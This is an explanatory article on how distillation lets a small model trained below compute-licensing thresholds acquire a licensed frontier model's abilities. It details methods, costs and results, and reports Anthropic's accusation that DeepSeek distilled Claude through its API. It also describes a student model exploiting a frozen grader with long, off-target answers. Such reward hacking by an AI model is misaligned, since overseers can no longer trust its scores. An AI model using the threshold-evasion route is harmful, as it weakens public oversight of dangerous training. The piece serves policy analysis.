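# Distillation of licensed frontier models into unlicensed smaller models

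## What a training licence covers and what distillation is

Distillation means training one artificial intelligence (AI) model on the outputs of another, so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Engineers have used it for more than a decade to make large models smaller and cheaper to run. Several proposals for controlling advanced AI would require developers to have a public licence for very large training runs but not for small ones. Distillation concerns governments because it can transfer abilities from a model that required a licence to one that did not.

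Suppose a country requires a licence for every training run above 10²⁶ operations. Developer A applies, passes the review and trains a large model with three times that amount. It then sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send prompts to the model and receive its answers. Developer B opens an ordinary account, sends several hundred thousand questions, saves the answers and trains a much smaller model on them. B's run takes 5 × 10²³ operations, one two-hundredth of the threshold, so B never applies for a licence. If the training works well, B's model can do much of what A's model does.

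A's model is the teacher and B's is the student. B never had the teacher's weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. The teacher's distilled descendants are the student and any later model trained on the student's outputs or built from the student's weights.

The operations in this example are floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic on a computer chip. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) define training compute as the total number of these operations in a training run, as distinct from the speed of the machine. In their example, an Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that pace, one chip would take about 10,000 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and 10,000 chips would take about a year.

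### Permission to train

A training licence is a public authority's approval of a training run, which the developer must obtain before the run begins. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches how such a licence could grow out of milder rules. At first, companies would only have to notify the government of a planned run. Later they would submit a risk assessment covering the model's expected abilities, the security of its weights and the plan for testing. This could perhaps be a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that operators of nuclear power plants write. Eventually the regulator might have to approve the run, as regulators now approve rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments.

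Belfield also sketches a separate approval step at release, when regulators could use independent tests to decide whether a company may deploy a high-risk model. A training run below the threshold, like Developer B's, would need no advance notice, but testers would still examine the resulting model before the developer releases it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work towards superintelligence, has published a far stricter draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to report all its training code and data in advance and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the facility. Runs below 10²² FLOP, about what 16 Nvidia H100 chips can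 do in a week, would not need approval. The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, so distillation runs would be covered.

Under this draft, Developer B would need approval and Developer A's run would be illegal. However, a ban on new runs leaves old models in use. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute by mid-2025, many of them with openly released weights, and any of those could serve as a teacher.

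*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four include approval before training, and two of the eight would license developers or users. Koopmanschap and Barten chose proposals with detailed enforcement measures, so their counts don't measure wider opinion.

According to Belfield, the broader idea of an international body dates from mid-2023, when several academics, companies and public figures, including the Pope and the UN Secretary-General, called for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Belfield's version would set standards and monitor individual firms and data centres. Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the international body should instead certify whole jurisdictions, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization does, and leave national regulators to oversee firms.

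There is no international licensing scheme for training runs. In September 2026, leaders and ministers of 21 countries, with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards and verify compliance. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), around 400 scientists called for an international body in October, but they had in mind containment standards and a registry of security incidents. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* lists the next occasions for discussion as an informal plenary of the UN General Assembly on 15 December 2026 and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. Scher and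 colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement is missing.

Rules in the European Union and the United States have also imposed duties on developers of large models without requiring them to get permission first. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to report their plans, security measures and safety test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that the order is no longer in force.

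The current American federal arrangement is looser still. In September 2026, six companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House, which Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes as a voluntary path towards self-regulation. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, says that the country has neither licensing for frontier AI nor legal authority to halt it. The second claim is slightly overstated, since Biometric Update reports that a government directive made Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models in June 2026. However, that directive concerned the use of finished models and did not affect permission to train one.

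### Why the trigger is compute

An authority that must decide on a training run before it starts needs a quantity it can know by then. Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by what the finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that in advance, and a model's abilities are sometimes discovered only after release.

Training compute has practical advantages that ability lacks. A developer can estimate it from the planned size of the model and its training data, then calculate it after training. Heim and Koessler point out that an outside party, such as a cloud provider, can check the figure without learning how the model works. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small firms. It correlates with ability too, since researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its error in predicting data,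 and abilities tend to improve as that error falls.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare thresholds based on risk, capabilities and compute. Risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, would be the ideal basis for a decision, but estimates of it are still highly unreliable. Tested capabilities are a better guide to risk than compute and easier to assess than risk itself. Compute is the crudest measure but is available earliest, so they propose using it as a first filter to pick out models for closer study.

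Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds are hard to get round because, for a given model architecture and training algorithm, a developer who cuts compute will generally end up with a weaker and therefore less risky model. Distillation gets round that condition by changing the training data, since the student learns from answers that draw on computation someone else has already done. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, therefore list distillation among the techniques that could produce a capable model below a threshold. They estimate that it reduces the compute needed by up to about tenfold, but warn that the experiments behind such estimates were not designed to measure the saving. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats the concern.

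*The Closing Window* (2026) names two conditions for an effective training threshold. Dangerous models must need large, monitored clusters of chips, and models that developers can train below the threshold must stay harmless. Distillation threatens the second condition. Missing a few models does limited damage if other rules, such as tests before release, still apply to them. A licensing scheme that leaves everything below the threshold unsupervised relies on the threshold far more heavily, so a capable student model undermines that scheme more.

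Critics of the IAEA comparison objected that AI is intangible software, which inspectors cannot count like nuclear material. Belfield grants that this may be true of the trained model but not of the training process, which needs expensive equipment and enormous amounts of electricity. That reply works for Developer A, but Developer B takes what it needs from the finished model, where Belfield grants that the objection may hold.

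### Public approval and private terms

In this field, "licence" can also mean a model licence, the private terms under which a developer lets other people use a model's weights. Meta, for instance, publishes the weights of its Llama models under a licence it wrote. Customers who only use a model through an app or an API accept terms of service instead. In the opening case, A holds a training licence from the state and B has accepted A's terms of service. No model licence is involved, because A has not released its weights. If A's terms forbid customers to train rival models on the outputs, B has broken its contract with A but complied fully with the licensing law.

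The two kinds of licence also differ in reach. A legislature makes rules for everyone in its territory, so it could extend the licensing duty to any model whose teacher needed a licence, even if the two developers never dealt with each other. Such an inheritance rule would not apply outside that territory, and an authority could enforce it only if it could tell that a model was a student. A contract ordinarily binds only those who accepted it. If B publishes the answers it saved, Developer C could train a model on them without having an account with A or promising A anything.

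### Distillation and its neighbours

*A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (2026) gives the aim of standard distillation as a formula:

E[ d( S(x), T(x) ) ] ≤ ε

Here x is a prompt, T(x) is the teacher's output and S(x) is the student's. d measures how far the two outputs differ on the task, E takes the average over a collection of prompts, and ε is a small tolerance. Training adjusts the student's weights until the average difference is within ε. The formula depends on the teacher only through its outputs, so the student can have a different size and internal design. The formula also does not require the student to reproduce the controls that kept the teacher safe.

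Copying weights differs from distillation because anyone who steals or lawfully downloads the file has the teacher itself, with all its abilities, and doesn't need to train anything. Fine-tuning also starts from existing weights, but continues training them on a little extra data, usually with less than 1% of the original compute, according to figures that Pistillo and Villalobos cite. At the end of 2024, they found more than 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of Llama on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

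Lawmakers have sometimes addressed only these copies. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, listed four kinds of "derivative" of a regulated model: an unmodified copy, a copy with certain changes after training, a copy with a limited amount of fine-tuning, and a copy combined with other software. B's student has its own weights, so it is none of these. One project can still involve both fine-tuning and distillation. A developer who downloads a small open model and trains it further on a larger model's answers has fine-tuned the small model and distilled the large one.

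Ordinary use of AI-written text is not distillation either. An office worker who drafts a letter with a chatbot is not training a model. The case is less clear when a developer gathers training text from the web and picks up pages that chatbots wrote. The developer's model learns from AI outputs, but distillation in the usual sense aims to reproduce a particular teacher's abilities, and nobody chose these pages for that purpose.

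Distillation is not in itself an offence. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described it in 2015 as a way to transfer what a large model, or a group of models, had learned into a small one. DistilBERT, a well-known early example, is 40% smaller than BERT, Google's openly released language model. Developers also routinely distil their own models. Google made Gemini 1.5 Flash in 2024 by distilling its larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The accusations between rival developers in 2025 and 2026 concern distilling another company's model without permission. A licensing authority would have reason to look at in-house distillation too, because a developer licensed for one large run could distil the result into a student model below the threshold and release that student without a second application.

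## How a student model learns from a teacher's outputs

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Anyone who runs the teacher on their own machines can record all of those probabilities. Developer B, as an API customer, may see only the tokens the model picked. Both kinds of output are useful for training. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) note in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* that developers today rely heavily both on matching a teacher's probabilities and on training with model-written text.

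### Matching the teacher's full probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, worked with models that sort images or speech sounds into classes. Such a model computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of class i and T is the temperature, which is normally 1. In a language model, the classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, and the model applies the formula at each position in the text.

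Suppose the teacher gives three candidate tokens the logits 4, 2 and 0. At temperature T = 1, their probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At T = 2, they are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The ranking stays the same, but the combined probability of the two less likely tokens rises from about 13% to about 33%.

Those less likely options contain information about how the teacher generalises. Given a photograph of a BMW, a good image model assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a much smaller one to "carrot". The label "BMW" alone contains no information about either. At T = 1, such probabilities can be so close to zero that they barely affect training. Raising the temperature increases them, which gives them more influence on training.

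The student's training then minimises this loss:

L = T² · KL(p, q) = T² · Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

The teacher's probabilities are p and the student's are q, both at temperature T. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Hinton and colleagues wrote the loss as a cross-entropy, −Σ p_i log q_i. The cross-entropy differs from the KL divergence only by a term that depends on the teacher alone, so both losses change the student's weights in the same way.

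Suppose a student gets the first logit right but swaps the other two, giving 4, 0 and 2. At T = 1 the loss is about 0.20. At T = 2 the KL divergence is about 0.15, and multiplying by T² = 4 gives a loss of 0.62, so the mistake about unlikely tokens counts about three times as much as at T = 1. The factor T² compensates for the higher temperature, which shrinks the adjustments to the student's weights roughly in proportion to 1/T². Developers often add a second loss for predicting the correct label, and without the factor, changing the temperature would change the balance between the two losses. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

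Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. In another run, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they adjusted one parameter, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It could have learned about 3s only from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

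A developer needs a set of inputs for this method and the teacher's full distribution for each. The inputs don't need to be labeled with correct answers. Because every example contains a whole distribution, the student can often learn from much less data than the teacher did.

The method requires access to the teacher's probabilities. Chi, Wu and colleagues point out in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) that it becomes difficult when teacher and student split text into tokens differently, because their lists of probabilities no longer line up. A very small student also cannot match all of the teacher's probabilities. Hinton and colleagues got better results for a network with only 30 units per layer at temperatures between 2.5 and 4 than at higher ones, which suggests that such a student does better when it ignores the least likely classes.

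### Training on the teacher's text

With text alone, the standard method is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's responses. The loss is the one that developers use for ordinary language-model training:

L = − Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the prompt, y_t is the t-th token of the teacher's response, and y_<t is the part of the response before it. If the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 0.5, that position adds 0.69 to the loss. If it gave 0.05, the position adds 3.0, and training changes the student more. The sum covers only the response, as *SODA* (2026) specifies, because the student has to learn to answer prompts, not write them.

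Text training has the same target as probability matching at T = 1 because, as Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explains, sampled text is an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution. But the estimate is rough. In the three-token example, the least likely token would appear about once in 63 samples, so the student would need many responses to the same prompt to learn where the teacher ranks it.

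*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes how a query to a teacher becomes a training example. Its training set had 2,674 questions, each with a correct answer. A script sent each question and its answer to GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, with a request for a short summary of the steps from one to the other. The request specified two markers to put around the steps so that the script could find them in the reply. If the script found nothing there, it tried once more. The question, explanation and answer together formed a training example, and the student trained on it with the loss above. The first attempt produced 1,915 usable explanations and the second another 493, which together covered about 90% of the questions. The researchers kept the remaining 266 questions without an explanation.

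That filter only checks whether an explanation exists. A stricter one compares the teacher's answer with a known correct answer and drops the example if they differ. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) compared several procedures of this kind. Some procedures improved the student by keeping the teacher's correct attempts and using the known answer to help replace or correct the wrong ones. Showing the teacher the answer every time made the student worse, probably because an explanation written backwards from an answer teaches little about how to find one. The GPT-5 mini procedure has the same weakness.

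A developer needs many prompts to train a student on a teacher's outputs. Chi and colleagues collected GPT-5-Chat's responses to 200,000 prompts and trained their students on those responses for three passes. Thinking Machines Lab used 400,000 prompts to teach mathematics to a model with 8 billion weights. After the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, the model's test score rose only with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so each further gain of the same size took more prompts than the one before.

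A student trained on a teacher's text can pick up the teacher's phrasing without picking up as much of its quality. Chi and colleagues trained one student this way and another with their own method. The first shared more short word sequences with the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, but its answers got lower marks.

Errors can also compound, especially in long answers. During training, the student always continues text that the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has no examples of how to recover, and each later step can take it further from anything it saw in training.

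### Training on reasoning traces

Many current models write out intermediate steps before the final answer. If Developer B can collect this reasoning trace r along with the answer a, the loss covers both:

L = − Σ_t log q(r_t | x, r_<t) − Σ_t log q(a_t | x, r, a_<t)

For a maths problem whose answer is "204", the second sum may cover one or two tokens. The first sum may cover thousands of tokens, which show the student a chain of steps small enough to imitate. The student also learns to write such steps itself, so it later uses more computation on each question.

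*TraceForge* (2026) describes how the idea developed. Distilling Step-by-Step trained small, specialised models to reproduce a teacher's rationale as well as its answer. Orca learned from longer explanations by larger models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek then used curated reasoning data to transfer abilities from its R1 model to smaller ones.

An experiment in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) shows how much depends on seeing the whole trace. The students learned to operate websites from records of a teacher doing so. Each block of the teacher's reasoning averaged about 1,000 characters. The researchers trained one student on the full records and three more on records with shortened or missing reasoning:

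| Reasoning in the training data | Tasks the student completed |
|---|---|
| Full | 41.5% |
| None | 33.6% |
| Cut to 500 characters per block | 31.0% |
| Cut to 250 characters per block | 26.8% |

Removing the reasoning reduced the student's successes by about a fifth. Cutting the reasoning short reduced them even more, probably because the student learned to stop reasoning partway through.

The evidence on summarized traces is weaker than the evidence on cut ones. The same researchers tried a teacher with a larger allowance for internal thinking, and its student completed only 24.4% of the tasks. They suspect that this teacher did more of its reasoning in hidden thinking and wrote a more condensed version into the visible trace. This is still a hypothesis, but it is plausible, because a summary gives the conclusion of each stage without the small steps between, so the student has to make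 larger leaps than it can manage. Providers that withhold traces from customers are relying on a similar effect, though *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) says that concealment does not prevent distillation.

A student trained on full traces can still reason badly. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) checked the individual steps in a model's answers to medical questions before and after distillation. Both versions answered 784 of the questions correctly, so a developer testing only final answers would see no difference on them. But of the clearly right or wrong steps in those answers, 22.1% were wrong before distillation and 37.5% were wrong after.

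Traces also take up far more memory in training than bare answers. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* notes that limited chip memory restricts trace length, so a developer with few chips may have to shorten them, risking the damage seen in the web experiment.

### The teacher as grader or source of tasks

In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The teacher can write the tasks, such as programming problems with tests that a correct program must pass, or it can score the student's attempts. Neither role requires the teacher to write answers for the student to copy.

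Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes both uses. In it, Anthropic accuses DeepSeek and two other companies of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts had Claude grade answers against lists of criteria, so that Claude served as the source of rewards. Anthropic also says that such campaigns can aim to produce tens of thousands of distinct tasks for reinforcement learning.

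Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, describe a grading procedure that needs only text from the teacher. For each prompt, the teacher writes four answers and the student writes eight. The teacher then compares the two sets and draws up between 4 and 12 criteria, with a weight for each. It marks every student attempt as passing or failing each criterion, without being told who wrote the attempt. The reward for attempt i is the weighted share of criteria that it passes:

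r_i = Σ_k w_k v_ik / Σ_k w_k

Each attempt's score is the total weight of the criteria it passes divided by the total weight of all the criteria. One problem is to find when n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 is divisible by 2024. It never is, because the first three terms equal n(n+1)(n+2), which is always even, so the whole expression is odd and no even number can divide it. The teacher set five criteria with weights adding up to 22. One student attempt factorised the expression and reasoned coherently but missed the general argument about odd and even numbers, and it scored 17/22, or 0.77. Another invented a derivation and guessed 337. It passed only the criterion for stating a final answer and scored 5/22, or 0.23. A judge that gave each attempt a single overall score put them much closer together, at 0.70 and 0.55.

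The update depends on how the eight rewards differ from one another. If all eight attempts pass a criterion, or all fail it, the student learns nothing from that criterion. The same is true of tasks, so a teacher that writes problems far too easy or too hard for the student wastes both models' compute.

Chi and colleagues instead trained a separate grading model, called a discriminator, which gives a score D to the teacher's answer y_T and to the student's answer y_S to the same prompt. The discriminator is trained to score the teacher's answer higher by minimising −log σ(D(y_T) − D(y_S)), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The student's reward is D(y_S), so it improves its score by writing answers that are harder for the discriminator to distinguish from the teacher's. The method needs only one teacher answer per prompt, collected in advance.

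A grader fails when the student finds a way to score well without answering well. When Chi and colleagues stopped updating their discriminator, the student began after about 300 training steps to write answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like the teacher's. Continuing to train the discriminator alongside the student prevented this over thousands of steps. A teacher that grades answers directly has a related weakness, because the student is rewarded for exploiting any mistake the teacher makes consistently.

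### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation combines reinforcement learning with the detailed feedback of probability matching. The student writes its own attempt, and the teacher scores every token of it. According to *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student determines where supervision applies and the teacher supplies the target probabilities there. The student therefore gets feedback on its own mistakes, which training on the teacher's text cannot offer. Thinking Machines Lab compares training on text to watching a grandmaster play chess, and on-policy distillation to having a coach rate each of your moves.

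The usual loss reverses the order of the two distributions. At each position in the student's text it is

KL(q, p) = Σ_v q(v) log(q(v) / p(v))

where v runs over the vocabulary, q is the student and p is the teacher. The order matters when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher solves a problem by one good method 49% of the time, by another good method 49% of the time, and muddles the two in the remaining 2%. A small student can either divide its attempts equally among all three or use the first method 96% of the time and the others 2% each.

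Under KL(p, q), which ordinary text training minimises, the even student has a loss of 0.32 and the concentrated student 1.24. Training therefore favours the even student, although it muddles a third of its attempts. Under KL(q, p), the losses are 0.68 and 0.58, which favours the concentrated student. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) calls the first behaviour mode-covering and the second mode-seeking, and says that developers generally prefer mode-seeking for models that generate text.

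Thinking Machines Lab describes a four-step procedure. The developer connects to the teacher, has the student generate responses, uses the teacher to compute the probability of each token in them, and updates the student by reinforcement learning. The reward for a token is log p − log q, where p is the teacher's probability for that token and q is the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the reward is about +0.41. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is about −2.48.

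In one example, a question concerned ice cubes in a frying pan, and the correct answer was zero because they melt. The student treated it as an arithmetic problem. The teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens that began this mistaken reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it.

A student can learn from just one probability per token. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found that using only the token the student had picked worked about as well as comparing the 4, 16 or 64 tokens it rated most likely. The teacher generates no text and processes each of the student's attempts in a single pass, which takes little compute. Thinking Machines Lab used about 77,000 prompts, starting from a model it had already trained on text from 400,000 prompts.

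However, the teacher must provide probabilities for text it did not write. Developer B could get these from a model whose weights it had downloaded, but not from an API that returns only text. The rubric method of Hong and colleagues works with such an API and still lets the student learn from its own attempts. On maths tests with the same teacher and student, it did better than the version that uses token probabilities.

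Hong and colleagues trace that result to the quality of the reward. Their rubric scored a randomly chosen correct attempt above a randomly chosen incorrect one 90% of the time. The teacher's token probabilities did so only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. Li and colleagues found a more useful signal, which ranked the correct attempt higher 73% of the time for one teacher and 75% for another. However, the two studies used different models and measured different signals. Hong and colleagues used the teacher's probability by itself, while Li and colleagues subtracted the student's.

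A useful signal doesn't guarantee that the student improves. Li and colleagues trained the same small student with two teachers of similar mathematical ability. The student closed more than 80% of its gap with one teacher but did not improve at all with the other, which was larger and slightly stronger. The researchers conclude that teacher and student need compatible ways of reasoning and that the teacher must have knowledge the student has not already met in training. In another experiment, a student that had improved through reinforcement learning lost all its gains when its own earlier version was the teacher. It fell to the same level when the teacher was a larger model from the same family, even though that model scored slightly higher than the student.

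The teacher's help also fades as the student's text gets longer, as *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) describes. Li and colleagues cut off student attempts at various points and let the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's after 1,000 tokens of student text, but only 2 points higher after 16,000, by which point the teacher was continuing a text unlike anything it would have written. Training went best with attempts of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens and became unstable at 10,000 or more, which is a drawback for long reasoning and for agents that work through many steps.

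A student can learn from several teachers or from itself. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version with several specialist teachers, in which each prompt goes to the teacher for its subject. In self-distillation, which *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* covers, the same model is both teacher and student. It writes an attempt without seeing the reference solution, then scores that attempt while looking at the solution.

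When a teacher and student reason too differently for on-policy distillation to work well, fine-tuning the student on the teacher's responses first can help. Li and colleagues tested this on a pair that did poorly with on-policy distillation alone. They fine-tuned the student on 200,000 of the teacher's responses, then ran on-policy distillation on about 30,000 further prompts. The student clearly outperformed one that had skipped the fine-tuning.

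## Which capabilities and safeguards the student acquires

In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and claimed to have nearly matched it. Vicuna's developers put their model at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights and LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion on up to 150 million tokens of data, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 new prompts without knowing which model had written them, and rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on standard tests of knowledge and coding, the students did no better than the models they started from, and some did worse.

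The students had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA model also used a list 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so 81% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT did when it answered the same prompt again. In one case, a student explained the difference between two learning algorithms with an introduction, a list and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors.

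Narrow training worked better than training on the general conversations. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers resembling those in Natural Questions, a test of facts about subjects on Wikipedia. The 13-billion-weight student scored 20 on that test before either kind of training, 15 after training on the general conversations, and 27 after training on these questions and answers. ChatGPT scored 31.

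Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge and ability from pre-training, the first stage in which it learns from general text. In their view, fine-tuning mostly teaches the model to use what it already has. In their experiments, starting with a larger model improved results far more than adding ChatGPT data. They acknowledged that better ways of collecting data, or using the teacher to supply rewards, might achieve more.

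### Reasoning from a stronger base model

By 2025, open base models were much stronger and some teachers wrote out long reasoning traces. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, on 800,000 samples generated with R1, which has 671 billion weights. For comparison, they trained the same base model without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on maths, coding and science problems. The scores below are percentages.

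| Test | Distilled from R1 | Reinforcement learning only | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 72.6 | 47.0 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 94.3 | 91.6 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 62.1 | 55.0 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.2 | 40.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled student did better on every test and came fairly close to its teacher, R1. However, the comparison leaves out the large-scale reinforcement learning that taught R1 to reason. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that distillation is economical, but going beyond present limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

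They also trained smaller students on the same samples. One with only 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9% on AIME, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a science test with four options per question, it scored 33.8%, compared with 49.9% for GPT-4o and about 25% for guessing. So a very small student could learn to work through maths problems without gaining much of the knowledge needed for the science test.

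Other researchers got large gains from far fewer examples. *s1* (2025) reports 56.7% on AIME for an instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-32B fine-tuned on 1,000 examples from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The training may not account for the whole score, because the researchers could also make the model reason for longer by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. *LIMO* (2025) reports 57.1% on AIME from 817 curated examples, about 1% of the data that earlier fine-tuned models used. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so small differences between these scores mean little.

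A thousand worked examples cannot contain much mathematics. *LIMO* attributes its result to knowledge the model gained in pre-training, which good examples of reasoning then taught it to use. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that the student performed almost as well when trained on incorrect solutions. The structure of the reasoning traces, such as checking earlier steps and backtracking, mattered much more than the content of each step.

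These results are consistent with the explanation from 2023. The newer base models had more knowledge, and the training data showed how to use it. A developer who starts from a strong open model can therefore get a lot of reasoning ability from a small number of outputs, but needs more data to add facts and skills that the base model lacks.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied distillation as a replacement for ordinary pre-training. Their students learned from a teacher's full probabilities, with no earlier training to build on. The models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights and trained on up to 512 billion tokens. The researchers measured each model's cross-entropy on ordinary text, which is lower when the model predicts the text better, and fitted this formula for the student's result:

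L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁ · L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

L_S is the student's cross-entropy and L_T the teacher's. N_S is the number of weights in the student and D_S the number of tokens it trains on. L̃_S is the cross-entropy the same student would reach through ordinary training on that many tokens. The other symbols are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their experiments. The formula predicted results to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used to fit it.

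The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer, so the student's cross-entropy approaches the teacher's. In the formula, the teacher's size and training data matter only through L_T, so two teachers that predict text equally well should produce equally good students.

Whether distillation saves compute depends on which costs count. Busbridge and colleagues write the total as

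C ≈ 3 F(N_S) D_S + F(N_T) · (a D_S + 3 b D_T)

where F(N) is the number of operations a model with N weights needs to process one token, N_T is the teacher's number of weights and D_T is the number of tokens it trained on. Setting a to 1 counts the teacher's work in producing probabilities for the student, and setting b to 1 counts the teacher's own training. Setting either to 0 leaves that cost out.

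For example, suppose a student with 1 billion weights trains on 100 billion tokens. Its teacher has 10 billion weights and trained on 200 billion tokens. F(N) is roughly 2N, so the student's training takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Adding the teacher's compute during distillation raises the total to 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and adding the teacher's training raises it to 1.46 × 10²² FLOP, about 24 times the compute for the student's training alone.

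When the teacher already exists and data or compute is limited, distillation produces a better student than ordinary training. With enough of either, ordinary training matches distillation, though larger students need more. If a developer must train a teacher just to produce one student, ordinary training always gives the better result for the same total compute. Training a teacher is therefore worthwhile only if the developer has other uses for it, such as selling access or distilling several students.

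Developer B is in the favourable position because Developer A has already trained the teacher. But the formula applies to students trained from the start on all the teacher's probabilities, which API customers usually cannot obtain. It also predicts cross-entropy, not scores on practical tasks, so it does not give a single saving to compare with the roughly tenfold estimate used in policy work.

### The capacity gap

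A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. In the formula, improving the teacher lowers L_T but raises the two factors that multiply the last bracket. Up to a point, the lower L_T outweighs this penalty. Beyond that point, the student matches the teacher so poorly that its own performance gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that it depends on how well the teacher and student can learn, which is affected by their training data as well as their size.

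Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found a similar effect with reasoning traces. They fine-tuned students of different sizes on solutions to 7,500 maths problems. One teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote long solutions with a lot of reflection, and another, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote short ones. The table gives the average score of each Qwen2.5 student on five maths tests:

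| Weights in student | Trained on long traces | Trained on short traces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

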